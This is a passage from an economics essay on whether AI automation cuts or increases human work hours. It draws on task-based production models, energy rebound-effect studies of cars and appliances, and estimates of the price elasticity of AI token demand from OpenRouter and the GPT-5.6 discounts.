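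Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. With ten tasks and a ten-hour day, each gets one hour. If AI takes over four, the other six get 100 minutes each, and the quality of each rises by two-thirds. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, the machine does not have to match the worker. If AI takes over k of n tasks, output rises as long as the quality of the machine's work, relative to what the worker achieved before, is greater than

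((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

When a machine takes over four tasks out of ten, its break-even quality is 0.6^1.5, or about 46% of the worker's. A machine that does those four tasks half as well as the worker did therefore still raises the value of the finished product, as long as the worker spends the freed time on the other six.

The formula is much more believable on whether output rises than on how much it rises. If the machine exactly matches the worker's old quality, the formula gives 21 times the output. But it would also give 1,024 times the output for a worker who worked twice as long, because each of the ten qualities would double. If we take the tenth root of the product, twice the time yields twice the output. The 46% threshold stays the same, but the gain when the machine matches the worker's old quality shrinks to 36%.

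The focus mechanism can raise wages because it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. Whether it preserves hours also depends on customers' willingness to pay for better work. A lawyer who spends the freed time on a better strategy for the same client works as many hours as before if the client will pay for them. The price elasticity ε measures how many more contracts clients want at a lower price, not whether they would pay more for a better one. Imas and Shukla, who are enthusiastic about the model, add that higher productivity and wages can still come with mass layoffs if customers do not buy enough of the extra output.

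Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which score an occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could help with, overstate displacement if the tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took the paper as a further reason to think that labor's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That goes further than the model, in which labor income *can* rise under partial automation if the machines are good enough and a task still needs a person.

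AI may also make a task easier without taking it over. *The Directions of Technical Change* covers this case with a formula for the share of the day that a worker spends on each task. When a worker becomes more skilled at a task, its time share changes in proportion to the skill index raised to the power (σ − 1)/(γ + σ), before the shares are scaled to add up to one. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks within the job, and γ measures how easily the worker can move effort from one task to another. Suppose a job has two equally important tasks, γ is 1, and the skill index for one task doubles. If σ is 2, the share of the day spent on that task rises from 50% to 56%. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 44%, because an improvement in one task is not worth much until the other improves too.

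For a law firm, the answer depends on whether better drafting can make up for less research. The formula also implies that time records are a poor guide to which tasks AI has taken over. An employee who spends less time on drafting after adopting AI may have handed the drafting to the AI, or may still do it but need less time, because they draft faster and the job requires a fixed amount of drafting.

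### Which case describes AI

Most writers agree that partial automation can help the people who do the remaining tasks, and that complete automation removes their jobs. Growiec (2021) builds a growth model on this distinction in *Automation, Partial and Full*. When machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the other steps rises, and scarce human work becomes the bottleneck for the whole economy. When machines can do every step, both the bottleneck and the demand for human work disappear. Writers disagree about how long the remaining steps will need people.

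In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans used the remark to ask when the last tenth would expand to fill the day and when the job would shrink. In the ten-task service, the last tenth would fill the day only if customers bought ten times as much, or paid for ten times as much human attention on each order. Gans thinks that judgment is likely to remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services, while displacement may be more direct in clerical work.

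The last tasks may stay with people for economic reasons, even if machines could do them. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied computer vision and concluded that partial automation is often the rational choice even in the long run. Their argument rests on scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to the resources put into it and imply that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Firms may therefore stop at a system that handles the easy cases and pay people to do the rest. *The Directions of Technical Change* reaches a similar result from the worker's side. Workers must spend time instructing AI and checking its output, so over some range of AI capability they use it for only part of the job. If the job requires something the tool cannot produce at all, the worker never hands over the whole job, however capable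 the tool becomes at the rest.

The argument for full automation is that such a permanent gap may not exist. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as data accumulate. When tasks depend on one another, spending should shift toward the tasks machines do badly, which is supposed to protect people's share of income. But in this model, machines improve at those tasks too, fast enough that in the limit automation spreads to every task and production relies entirely on capital. The model doesn't predict when this would happen, and the result depends on data being available for the tasks people still do. Judgment about an unusual client may leave few records to learn from, though companies now have a strong reason to create them.

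The savings from automating a task also depend on how many other tasks the job includes. Imas and Shukla compare two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. A firm saves the worker's whole salary if that task is the only one the worker still does, but it still needs the worker if 19 other tasks remain. Firms therefore have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and Imas and Shukla worry more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, whose jobs combine at least seven or eight tasks. Among cognitive jobs, the same reasoning applies to work such as transcription, where one task takes up most of the day.

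A reader of their essay pointed out an uncomfortable implication for the consultants. Firms would have little reason to automate the job until AI could do nearly all of it, and then they would have a strong reason to automate the rest. The reader summarized what the model implies for workers in such jobs as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." *O-Ring Automation* supports part of this, finding that adoption comes in jumps even if machine quality improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds jumps for a different reason. It models a workflow as a sequence of steps, where AI is worth using when it can handle several steps in a row. A better AI model may bring little benefit until it can complete a longer run of steps, and then the benefit comes all at once.

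If adoption works like this, employment and wages in an occupation could look healthy right until they fall. A σ estimated before the fall would be low, so the condition that ε exceed σ would seem easy to meet. Something similar happened with power plant fuels. EIA notes that earlier studies generally found no significant substitution between coal and the other two fuels, because coal was cheap enough to remain the main source of round-the-clock power. Then cheap shale gas and efficient combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to make more electricity, let generators run gas plants through the night.

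Firms can also redefine jobs as AI takes over parts of them. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a separate technical team checks the equipment and software. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could combine consultation with supervision of the AI in one broad job, or assign them to different specialists. If the hospital splits the two tasks, a study that counts hours under the old job title would record a loss, even if the hospital had moved some of those hours to a new title.

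## Price studies of energy use

Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers human hours depends heavily on ε, which researchers can only find by watching what customers do. Energy economists similarly have to watch drivers to learn how fuel efficiency affects driving, but people rarely get a more efficient car with nothing else changed. Gasoline prices, however, rise and fall for every driver, so most researchers measure how much less people drive when gasoline becomes more expensive and use the answer to predict how much more they would drive in a more efficient car.

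### Reading a price elasticity as rebound

For a car, the direct rebound is the percentage by which driving increases when fuel economy improves by 1%. The fuel cost of a mile is the price of gasoline divided by miles per gallon, so a 1% fall in the price and a 1% gain in fuel economy lower it by about the same amount. Symmetry is the assumption that drivers respond to both changes alike because they respond only to the cost of a mile. Under this assumption, a gasoline price elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of 0.5, or 50%, as it did for the air conditioner.

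Researchers have used several elasticities to estimate the rebound. *Heterogeneity in the rebound effect* (Frondel, Ritter and Vance, 2011) sets out four of them and the conditions under which each equals the rebound.

| What the researcher relates | Equals the rebound if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to fuel economy | Always, by definition | Drivers choose their own fuel economy |
| Distance to fuel cost per kilometer | Drivers cannot influence fuel prices, and only the cost per kilometer matters to them | The cost depends partly on the car they chose |
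| Fuel use to fuel price | Both conditions hold and fuel economy stays constant | People also buy different cars when prices change |
| Distance to fuel price | Both conditions hold and fuel economy stays constant | It tells us nothing about whether symmetry is true |

Frondel and colleagues prefer the last one, because fuel prices vary a lot and a single household cannot affect them.

Estimates of rebound can differ depending on whether they are based on fuel sales or distance driven. Gillingham (2011), in *How Do Consumers Respond to Gasoline Price Shocks*, matched registrations of new cars in California to odometer readings from compulsory smog checks. When gasoline became 1% more expensive, people drove new cars about 0.15% less over roughly two years, and buyers chose cars with about 0.09% better fuel economy. Gasoline use therefore fell by about 0.24%. An analyst would estimate a rebound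 of 24% from fuel sales alone, but 15% from odometer readings alone.

The 15% and 24% figures could both be right. If a regulation fixes the fuel economy of new cars, only extra driving can reduce the saving, so 15% is the better figure. If engineers get more out of every gallon and buyers can take some of the gain as a heavier car, 24% is closer. The industry formula for labor includes this second kind of response through σ, so the equivalent figure for labor is the change in hours when the wage changes, not the change in sales.

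Plug-in hybrids widen the gap between the price elasticities of gasoline use and driving. Grigolon, Park and Remy (2025) studied 49,443 German drivers, about 3% of them with plug-in hybrids, who recorded their refueling in a phone app between 2016 and 2021. They point out that a plug-in driver can use less gasoline by charging the battery more often, without driving any less. Similarly, if wages rise, an employer with access to AI can buy fewer hours of labor and still deliver as many contracts, so the response of hours to wages is a poor measure of client demand.

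### Do people treat price and efficiency alike?

Gillingham also simulated a policy that taxed new cars with poor fuel economy and paid rebates on those with good fuel economy. In the simulation, the average fuel economy of new cars rose by 15% and driving rose by just over 1%. This is a direct rebound of about 7%, half of what the price elasticity implied. Gillingham's dissertation, *The consumer response to gasoline price changes* (2011), calls this "suggestive evidence" that the rebound from such policies may be closer to zero than the price elasticity is.

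This is weak evidence against symmetry. Among buyers who changed cars, fuel economy rose by 22% and driving by 3%, a rebound of 14%, which is almost the same as the price elasticity. The model's driving equation includes the gasoline price and fuel economy only as a ratio, so it assumes that drivers treat them alike. Any gap between the rebound and the price elasticity has to come from something else, such as which buyers switch and what kind of car they choose.

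Linn (2016), in *The Rebound Effect for Passenger Vehicles*, estimated the two responses separately, using 229,851 vehicles from the 2009 US household travel survey. People who expect to drive a lot may buy efficient cars, so Linn used an instrumental variable, something that affects fuel economy but is otherwise unrelated to driving. The instrument was the price of gasoline in the month the household got the car, since buyers choose more efficient cars when gasoline is expensive. Linn also controlled for the fuel economy of the household's other cars, because a family may use its more efficient car for longer trips.

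With this method, a 1% gain in the fuel economy of all of a household's cars raised driving by 0.4%. An ordinary regression that compared cars of the same model gave 0.2%. A 1% rise in the gasoline price reduced driving by only 0.09% to 0.2%, and most of those estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Linn warns against concluding that drivers care more about efficiency than about gasoline prices. The survey lasted about a year, so the price estimates reflect quick reactions, while households had owned their cars for about five years on average and had time to adjust to them.

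German data seem to agree with Linn's. In *Drivers' response to fuel taxes and efficiency standards*, Frondel and Vance (2017) studied 1,791 one-car households that kept travel diaries for about six weeks each spring for two or three years. When they compared each household with itself in other years, a 1% gain in kilometers per liter went with 0.67% more driving, while a 1% rise in the fuel price went with 0.39% less. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two responses were equal in size. When they used the vehicle tax rate as an instrument for fuel economy, the estimate was 0.69, but its standard error of 0.62 was too large to rule out equality. An earlier version, *Fuel Taxes versus Efficiency Standards*, used data only up to 2012 and found no statistical difference between the responses.

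Another reason to doubt the 0.67 is that only about 17% of the households changed cars during the survey, so much of the variation in kilometers per liter must have come from how people used the same car. Long trips on open roads use less fuel per kilometer and also add distance. In the study, households got about 4% more kilometers per liter when they went on holiday by car. Frondel and Vance control for holidays, but other long trips would also raise both kilometers per liter and distance, making it look as if efficiency caused the extra driving.

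According to Gillingham and colleagues, drivers may respond more to the price of fuel because they see it whenever they pay, or more to efficiency because it lasts as long as the car. Employers could likewise respond more to wages, which they see on every payroll, than to a productivity gain from AI, which may be hard to notice. Or they could respond more to the productivity gain because it may seem more permanent than a dip in wages. The estimated response to efficiency ranges from about half the response to price, in Gillingham's simulation, to about twice, in Linn's survey. A forecaster who uses a wage elasticity to estimate the rebound in hours should allow for an error of about a factor of two in either direction.

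### Giving people a better machine

A more direct method is to replace people's machines and measure how their use changes. Lucas Davis used data from a government-sponsored trial in which 98 American participants received washing machines that used 48% less energy per wash. Researchers had monitored the old machines for two months beforehand, so Davis could compare each household's use before and after the change. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009), in *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect*, report that households washed 5.6% more clothes by weight. If energy use had risen in proportion, the energy saving would have fallen from 48% to 45%, a rebound of about 6%. The actual rebound is probably lower, because people mostly put more clothes in each load, and part of the response was to savings on water and detergent.

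Davis estimated that people's time makes up 80–90% of the full cost of washing clothes, so even halving the energy bill hardly changes the total. Many cognitive services also take up the customer's time. A client who pays less for a legal opinion still has to read it and decide what to do, so they may not order many more.

Before-and-after comparisons are less reliable when researchers rely on a forecast of the saving. Suppose that engineers expect a new boiler to save 20% of a home's gas, the true potential is 15%, and the household saves 14%. Rebound is about 7%, but measured against the forecast it would look like 30%. Fawcett's *Identifying the limits of the rebound effect* collects explanations other than rebound for savings that fall short of expectations. An AI vendor can likewise overestimate the hours its product will save, and a firm that then kept more staff than the forecast implied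 would seem to have a large rebound.

For cooling, Sorrell and colleagues found only two usable studies. In 1979 Jerry Hausman used data on 46 American households with separately metered room air conditioners to estimate a rebound of 4% in the short run and 26.5% in the long run. In 1986 Dubin and colleagues studied between 214 and 396 Florida households that did not choose the efficiency of their cooling equipment. They estimated a rebound of 1% to 26%.

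### When the machine is also different

An experiment on real products measures more than the response to a lower running cost. Mexico paid people to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Households that replaced a refrigerator used only 7% less electricity afterward, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new refrigerators may have been much larger and the new air conditioners quieter, and that the payments left households with more money to spend. A zero-cost breakthrough would bring none of these changes, so the result reflects the effect of the policy and not of efficiency alone.

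A change in quality can also reduce the rebound. In 2009 the US government ran Cash for Clunkers, a two-month program that subsidized new, more efficient cars for owners of old ones. Only old cars rated at 18 miles per gallon or less qualified. West, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *Vehicle miles (not) traveled*, compared Texas households just on either side of that line, which were similar in income, location and past driving. By May 2010 both groups were equally likely to have bought a new car, so the program had only brought purchases forward. The eligible buyers had chosen more efficient cars, but these were also cheaper, smaller and less powerful. Over the next two years, the eligible households drove no more than the others.

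West and colleagues split the effect on gasoline use into three parts:

change in gasoline use = −1 + (extra driving because a mile costs less) + (change in driving because the car is different)

Each term is the percentage change for a 1% gain in fuel economy. Their explanation is that the positive second term and the negative third term canceled out, although the experiment could not measure them separately. Studies of gasoline prices capture only the second term, because the car stays the same when the price changes. They are suited to forecasting the effect of a gasoline tax but can give badly wrong forecasts for a rule that makes people buy different cars.

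AI services nearly always change the speed and quality of the work as well as its cost, and those changes can also affect demand. A study of how clients responded to past changes in lawyers' fees would miss these effects. The best evidence would come from clients who received the AI product for reasons unrelated to how many contracts they needed.

### How large the rebound is

Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence on household energy in rich countries. They gave a best guess of direct rebound for each use of energy and concluded that it should generally be below 30%.

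| Use of energy | Range of estimates | Best guess | Studies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3–87% | 10–30% | 17 | High |
| Heating | 0.6–60% | 10–30% | 9 | Medium |
| Cooling | 1–26% | 1–26% | 2 | Low |
| Other | 0–41% | Under 20% | 3 | Low |

Gillingham and colleagues narrowed their review to recent studies with stronger methods and found short- and medium-run elasticities of 0.05 to 0.40 for driving, gasoline and electricity. Most imply a rebound of 5–25%. Studies of poorer countries, whose data the reviewers consider much less reliable, mostly gave elasticities of 0.10 to 0.40. All of these estimates imply a rebound far below 100%, the threshold for backfire.

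Estimates vary widely around these averages from place to place. The German estimates are far above the typical range, and studies that measured the response to fuel efficiency itself have found rebounds of 75–81% among Swiss households and 7.5–10% among Danish ones. *Heterogeneity in price elasticity* (Weber, 2023) notes that studies of aggregate data put the elasticity of driving at around 0.1 in the short run and 0.3 in the long run, while studies of individual households often find considerably more. Frondel and colleagues found that German households that drove little responded much more strongly to price than households that drove a lot. Since heavy drivers burn most of the fuel, the average household's elasticity overstates the change in total fuel use.

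### Common errors

Many of the highest estimates, such as Sarah West's 2004 figure of 87% for the US, come from comparing different people at one point in time. In comments to US regulators, Linn described two households, one with a long commute and one with a short commute. The household with the long commute may buy an efficient car to save fuel, and a researcher who compares the two will think that the car made them drive more. The bias can also go the other way, if people who care about the environment buy efficient cars and drive less. Even with odometer data, Gillingham's estimate of the price elasticity was 0.21 when it ignored the link between the car people choose and how much they plan to drive, and 0.15 when it accounted for that link.

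Estimates also depend on how long people have had to respond. A driver can skip a trip tomorrow but needs years to move closer to work. *VMT Elasticities*, a guide from the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, puts effects within a year at about a third of the long-run effect. The long run matters most to forecasters, but it is harder to measure. Nearly all long-run estimates either compare different people or use a formula to extrapolate from this year's response to later years, and Gillingham and colleagues trust the short- and medium-run figures more.

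A third error arises because electricity powers many services. Suppose that cooling uses 20% of a household's electricity and has an elasticity of 0.4, while everything else has an elasticity of 0.025. The household's overall elasticity for electricity is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025, or 0.10. Applying that figure to a more efficient air conditioner would predict a rebound of 10%, when the actual rebound would be 40%. Estimates based on token prices have the same problem, because people use tokens for translation, programming and idle conversation, and demand for each may respond differently to price.

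### From gallons to hours

Even a perfect estimate for fuel could not serve as an estimate for labor, because fuel is a small part of the cost of driving. In a VTPI example, fuel makes up about 25% of the total cost of a vehicle, so a long-run elasticity of 0.3 with respect to the price of fuel becomes 1.2 with respect to total cost. In the industry formula, R = sε + (1 − s)σ, the fuel figure is the first term, sε = 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. If clients responded equally strongly to the price of legal work, and lawyers' pay made up 60% of that price, the first term would be 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. A σ of 0.5 between labor and other inputs would add 0.2, bringing the rebound in hours to 92%. The low rebounds for cars therefore do not imply that most of the hours AI saves will stay saved. The conversion from 0.3 to 1.2 is rough, because it assumes that drivers respond to insurance and car payments as they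 do to fuel, although they owe those whether or not they drive.

Energy researchers have occasionally looked at rebound in hours. Sorrell and colleagues describe a "rebound effect with respect to time", in which faster transport may encourage people to live further from work, so that they spend about as long commuting as before. In the terms used here, the rebound in time is close to 100%. But commuters are using their own time, and an employer who pays for each hour may behave differently.

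To estimate rebound in paid hours, a researcher would need a productivity gain that did not depend on how much work employers expected, a record of hours before and after the gain, and the price and quality of what customers received. Wage studies provide the hours but not the productivity gain, while trials of AI tools measure the gain but usually not how customers responded.

### A checklist for elasticities

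These questions apply to any elasticity that someone offers as a rebound estimate, whether for fuel, tokens or labor.

1. Does it measure use of the input or use of the service? Gallons and miles gave 24% and 15% in California, and tokens, contracts and lawyers' hours can move in different directions.
2. Whose price changed, and what share of the customer's total cost is it? Without the share, nobody can apply the figure to another input.
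3. Why did the price or the efficiency change? If users chose it because of their plans, the estimate mixes cause and effect.
4. Does it compare the same people over time, or different people at one time?
5. How long did people have to respond?
6. Did quality, speed or size change as well? A pure price elasticity leaves these out, and a product trial includes them.
7. Does one price cover several services?
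8. Is it about households or firms, and where? Nearly all the direct rebound estimates for energy describe households, and the Swiss figure is about eight times the Danish one.

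## Price studies of AI use

Token prices are easier to observe than the cost of driving a mile because AI companies post them publicly. Some marketplaces also publish how many tokens each model handles every day. Economists have used these records to estimate the price elasticity of AI use, and most of their estimates are near 1. Above 1, a price cut raises total spending on tokens. The meaning of an elasticity near 1 depends heavily on what buyers could switch to when the price changed.

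### One model, many sellers

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models through one account. Some are open models, which any company with enough computing power can download and run. By December 2025, 90 companies sold access to models there, and more than 20 of them sold some of the same open models, often at very different prices. Closed models, such as OpenAI's, cost nearly the same everywhere, so the study's estimates use only open models.

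Better models cost more and attract more users, which can make buyers look indifferent to price. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by narrowing the comparison in steps. They used 32,539 daily observations to relate the tokens each seller handled per day for each model to price, speed, delay, and the length of text the seller accepted.

| What the comparison holds constant | ε | Standard error |
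|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each date, and each seller's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The 0.55 estimate comes partly from comparing strong, expensive models with weak, cheap ones. The 1.08 comes from comparing sellers of the same model, but a cheap seller may also be better in ways the data don't record, such as reliability. The 1.11 comes from following each seller as its price changes relative to the prices of others selling the same model on the same days.

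An elasticity above 1 for the whole market would support the Jevons paradox, because spending on tokens would rise as the price fell. If the price equals the cost of the computing, more resources would also go into computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.11 but read it as evidence against the paradox, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from other sellers. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise to 111 million, while the other's fall to 94 million. The first company's elasticity is about 1.1, but total sales have risen by only 2.5% after a 5% fall in the average price, so the elasticity for the model as a whole is 0.5. If a single seller's elasticity is barely above 1, the whole market's is probably below 1.

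The size of the gap is unknown, and the standard error of the 1.11 estimate is compatible with anything from about 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter also lets customers leave the choice of seller to its software, which favors low prices, so the software accounts for part of the measured response. Demirer and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run, since firms may take months to decide how much to use AI, and a price that falls year after year could have a much larger effect than day-to-day changes.

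Their sample also differs from typical business customers. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6% of businesses on the corporate spending platform Ramp use open or Chinese models.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract lists four findings instead of six, refers to OpenRouter data but not the Microsoft data also used in the earlier paper, and does not mention an elasticity or the Jevons paradox. The 1.11 figure therefore comes from the 2025 paper, whose abstract describes the elasticities as "preliminary".

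### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A much larger price change came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models on July 9: Sol (the most powerful), Terra (mid-range), and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). From July 27 to August 14, developers who bought Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half price. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

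Terra's new list price was $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which matches OpenRouter's page for the model. With the additional half-price offer, buyers paid 40% of the original price for Terra and 10% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (2026) reports the change in use. Because percentages are misleading for changes this large, the table calculates each elasticity as the logarithm of the ratio of new to old token use, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old price.

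| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Implied ε | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.1 | 1.4 times as much |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 1.9 | 2.2 times as much |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | – | 1.1 times as much |

The full discounts applied for 16 of the 19 days. Allowing for the three days at half price raises the elasticities to about 1.3 for Luna and 2.0 for Terra.

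These figures, like those for individual sellers, include customers who switched from other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose 7.1 percentage points, from 0.7% to 7.8%. Rival companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain in share came from rivals. Because the two models started with such a small share, switching about seven of every hundred tokens to them would be enough to explain the whole rise. An elasticity above 1 for Terra and Luna is therefore compatible with a market elasticity close to zero.

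It is also compatible with a higher one. Shares always add up to 100%, so rivals would have lost share even if none of the growth in Terra and Luna use had come from them. Most large AI companies handled more tokens during the promotion than before, although Anthropic did not. To separate new use from diverted use, a researcher would need to know how many tokens rivals would have sold without the discounts.

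Earlier launches suggest that cheap models can enlarge the market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, according to Demirer and colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both fast and inexpensive, gained many users without visibly reducing the use of other popular models. These comparisons cover only 20 days on either side of each launch, and the market was growing quickly anyway.

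Usage after the GPT-5.6 promotion is harder to explain with a simple elasticity. When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet over the next six days customers used 1.38 times as many tokens per day as during the promotion. This growth more likely came from developers still expanding their use of models they had built into their software during the promotion than from the higher price. Only about a third of the customers who tried the models kept using them, so those who stayed must have been much heavier users than average.

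The episode had other weaknesses as an experiment. The discounts began when the models were less than three weeks old, and new models often gain users for weeks regardless of price. Sol, which launched on the same day as those models, provides a partial check. Its use barely changed until it got its own half-price offer on August 17, then jumped immediately. But some of Sol's users may have moved to the discounted models, which would hide growth in Sol. The timing of the discounts was also not random. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI from cheaper Chinese models and from customers who had become much more interested in price.

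### Estimates from models of buyers' choices

In a structural estimate, a researcher models how buyers choose among products and finds the parameter values that best reproduce the market shares, rather than following a price change. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, applied this method to weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026.

The first obstacle was that AI companies rarely change the price of an existing model. Changes over time in the same model's price made up about 0.02% of all price variation. Lisk therefore grouped models by company and tier, such as a company's flagship models, and used each group's average price, which varies more. The resulting elasticity was 0.78. But the average also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within the group, so part of the apparent price cut comes from buyers' choices.

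The model also requires an assumption about how many tokens buyers could have bought but didn't. Lisk assumed that the potential market was twice as large as observed use. If it was 1.5 times as large, the elasticity is 1.10, so whether the elasticity is above or below 1 depends on an assumption that nobody can check. The estimates agree more closely on which models compete with each other. When a group of open or closed models became more expensive, customers switched to other groups of the same kind about 15 times as readily as to groups of the other kind.

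Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a price elasticity of use of about 0.7 from 261 model versions on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026. They had hoped to use the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 release as a price shock, because its models were priced at about a tenth of its rivals'. But the rivals hardly changed their prices. The same method also gave similar estimates for other eight-week periods, so it was measuring the ordinary difference in use between expensive and cheap models.

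Zhang and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49, using only cases where a company changed the price of an existing closed model. They also found that about 12% of buyers reconsider their choice of model in a given week. On that estimate, less than half of the eventual response occurs within four weeks of a price change, so studies of short discounts and daily prices miss much of the response.

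If AI companies set prices to maximize profit, their margins imply an elasticity between about 1.4 and 1.9, which is higher than the estimates based on sales. A company facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and still take in more money. Either the sales-based estimates are too low, perhaps because they miss some of the quality that buyers pay for, or companies are keeping prices low to win customers.

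Elasticity estimates for cloud computing, where firms rent computers by the hour, vary similarly. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, needed an elasticity to work out whether cryptocurrency mining would use less electricity if it did useful calculations. They found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI models, so they collected three for cloud computing. A study of Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 estimated an elasticity of 1.2. More recent studies estimated 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of rented machines, and about 0.5 for customers choosing between regular and spare capacity. Demand may have become less elastic as the market matured, but the studies use different methods, and none covers all computing.

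These estimates all cover particular sellers, models or types of machine, so they include switching between them and probably overstate how much total AI use responds to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, but it found that people used some very cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that they consumed more tokens in total.

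### Which price fell?

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the growth in AI use. Customers used 12 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026, an increase of about 35-fold per year. If the elasticity is below 1, falling prices can explain only a small part of this growth, and the size of that part depends on which price is used.

According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. On an ability scale from 0 to 1, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. The journal version of the paper, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes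 that firms use lower prices to buy better AI.

Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a token fell 71% a year after adjusting for ability, speed and other features, while the average price paid fell 17% a year. Dividing the same growth in token use by each of these rates gives very different apparent elasticities.

| Price | Fall per year | Apparent ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | 97% | 1.0 |
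| Token adjusted for quality | 71% | 2.9 |
| Average token bought | 17% | 19 |

None of these rows gives a real elasticity, because better models, new kinds of software and new customers also raised token use. The GPT-4 figures also cover a slightly different period. Still, anyone who compares a chart of token use with a chart of token prices is implicitly choosing one of these rows.

Another problem with the average price paid is that it depends on what buyers choose. Roytburg reports that American businesses on Ramp paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a fall of 41%. Part of the fall came from price cuts, and part from companies steering employees toward mid-range models. The second part is a result of customers' behavior, so it can't be used to explain that behavior.

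### The price of a finished task

Models differ in how many tokens they use to review a contract or write a working program. Zhang and colleagues found that, among models of similar ability and price, those that reason at length before answering attract less use. They attribute this to the extra tokens these models use for a given task. If a law firm's AI tool used three times as many tokens for the same job in September 2026 as in March, the job would cost about 77% more at the average prices in Ramp's data, even though each token had become 41% cheaper.

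When the listed price per token rises, users' actual costs can rise by less. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, followed OpenRouter users who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which had twice the listed price per token. Their actual cost per million tokens rose by only 49% to 92%, partly because the new model wrote shorter answers to long prompts. The comparison doesn't account for whether GPT-5.5 finished the work in fewer attempts.

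*Judgement in the Age of Jev* makes the general point for machine evaluation, arguing that the price that matters is the total cost of a usable evaluation within a workflow. If someone checks every attempt and the AI tries again after each failure, the average cost of a finished task is

cost = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an AI tool uses 20,000 tokens at $5 per million to review a contract, and a lawyer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each attempt. The tokens cost 10 cents per attempt. Half of the attempts are usable, so a finished review costs about $200. A newer agent uses 400,000 tokens at $1 per million, and 80% of its attempts are usable. The price of a token has fallen by 80% and the token bill per attempt has quadrupled, but a finished review now costs about $125. Clients respond to the 37% fall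 in the price of the review, which comes from the lawyer checking fewer failed attempts.

OpenAI has started to report costs per task. It said Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. But this figure covers only what OpenAI charges, and a law firm also has to pay for checking the work. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. If AI companies charged this way, their price lists would come much closer to the price researchers need.

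### From tokens to hours

In the contract example, the lawyer's time per finished review falls from 2 hours to 1.25. Total hours fall too unless clients order enough extra reviews to offset the savings. The table starts from 100 reviews and compares two possible elasticities of demand.

| | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | +45% | +75% |
| Tokens | 18 times as many | 22 times as many |
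| Apparent token elasticity | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Lawyers' hours | −9% | +9% |

The token records are almost the same in both columns, so an analyst who had only those records would conclude that each case is a Jevons paradox, even though the lawyers' hours fall in one and rise in the other.

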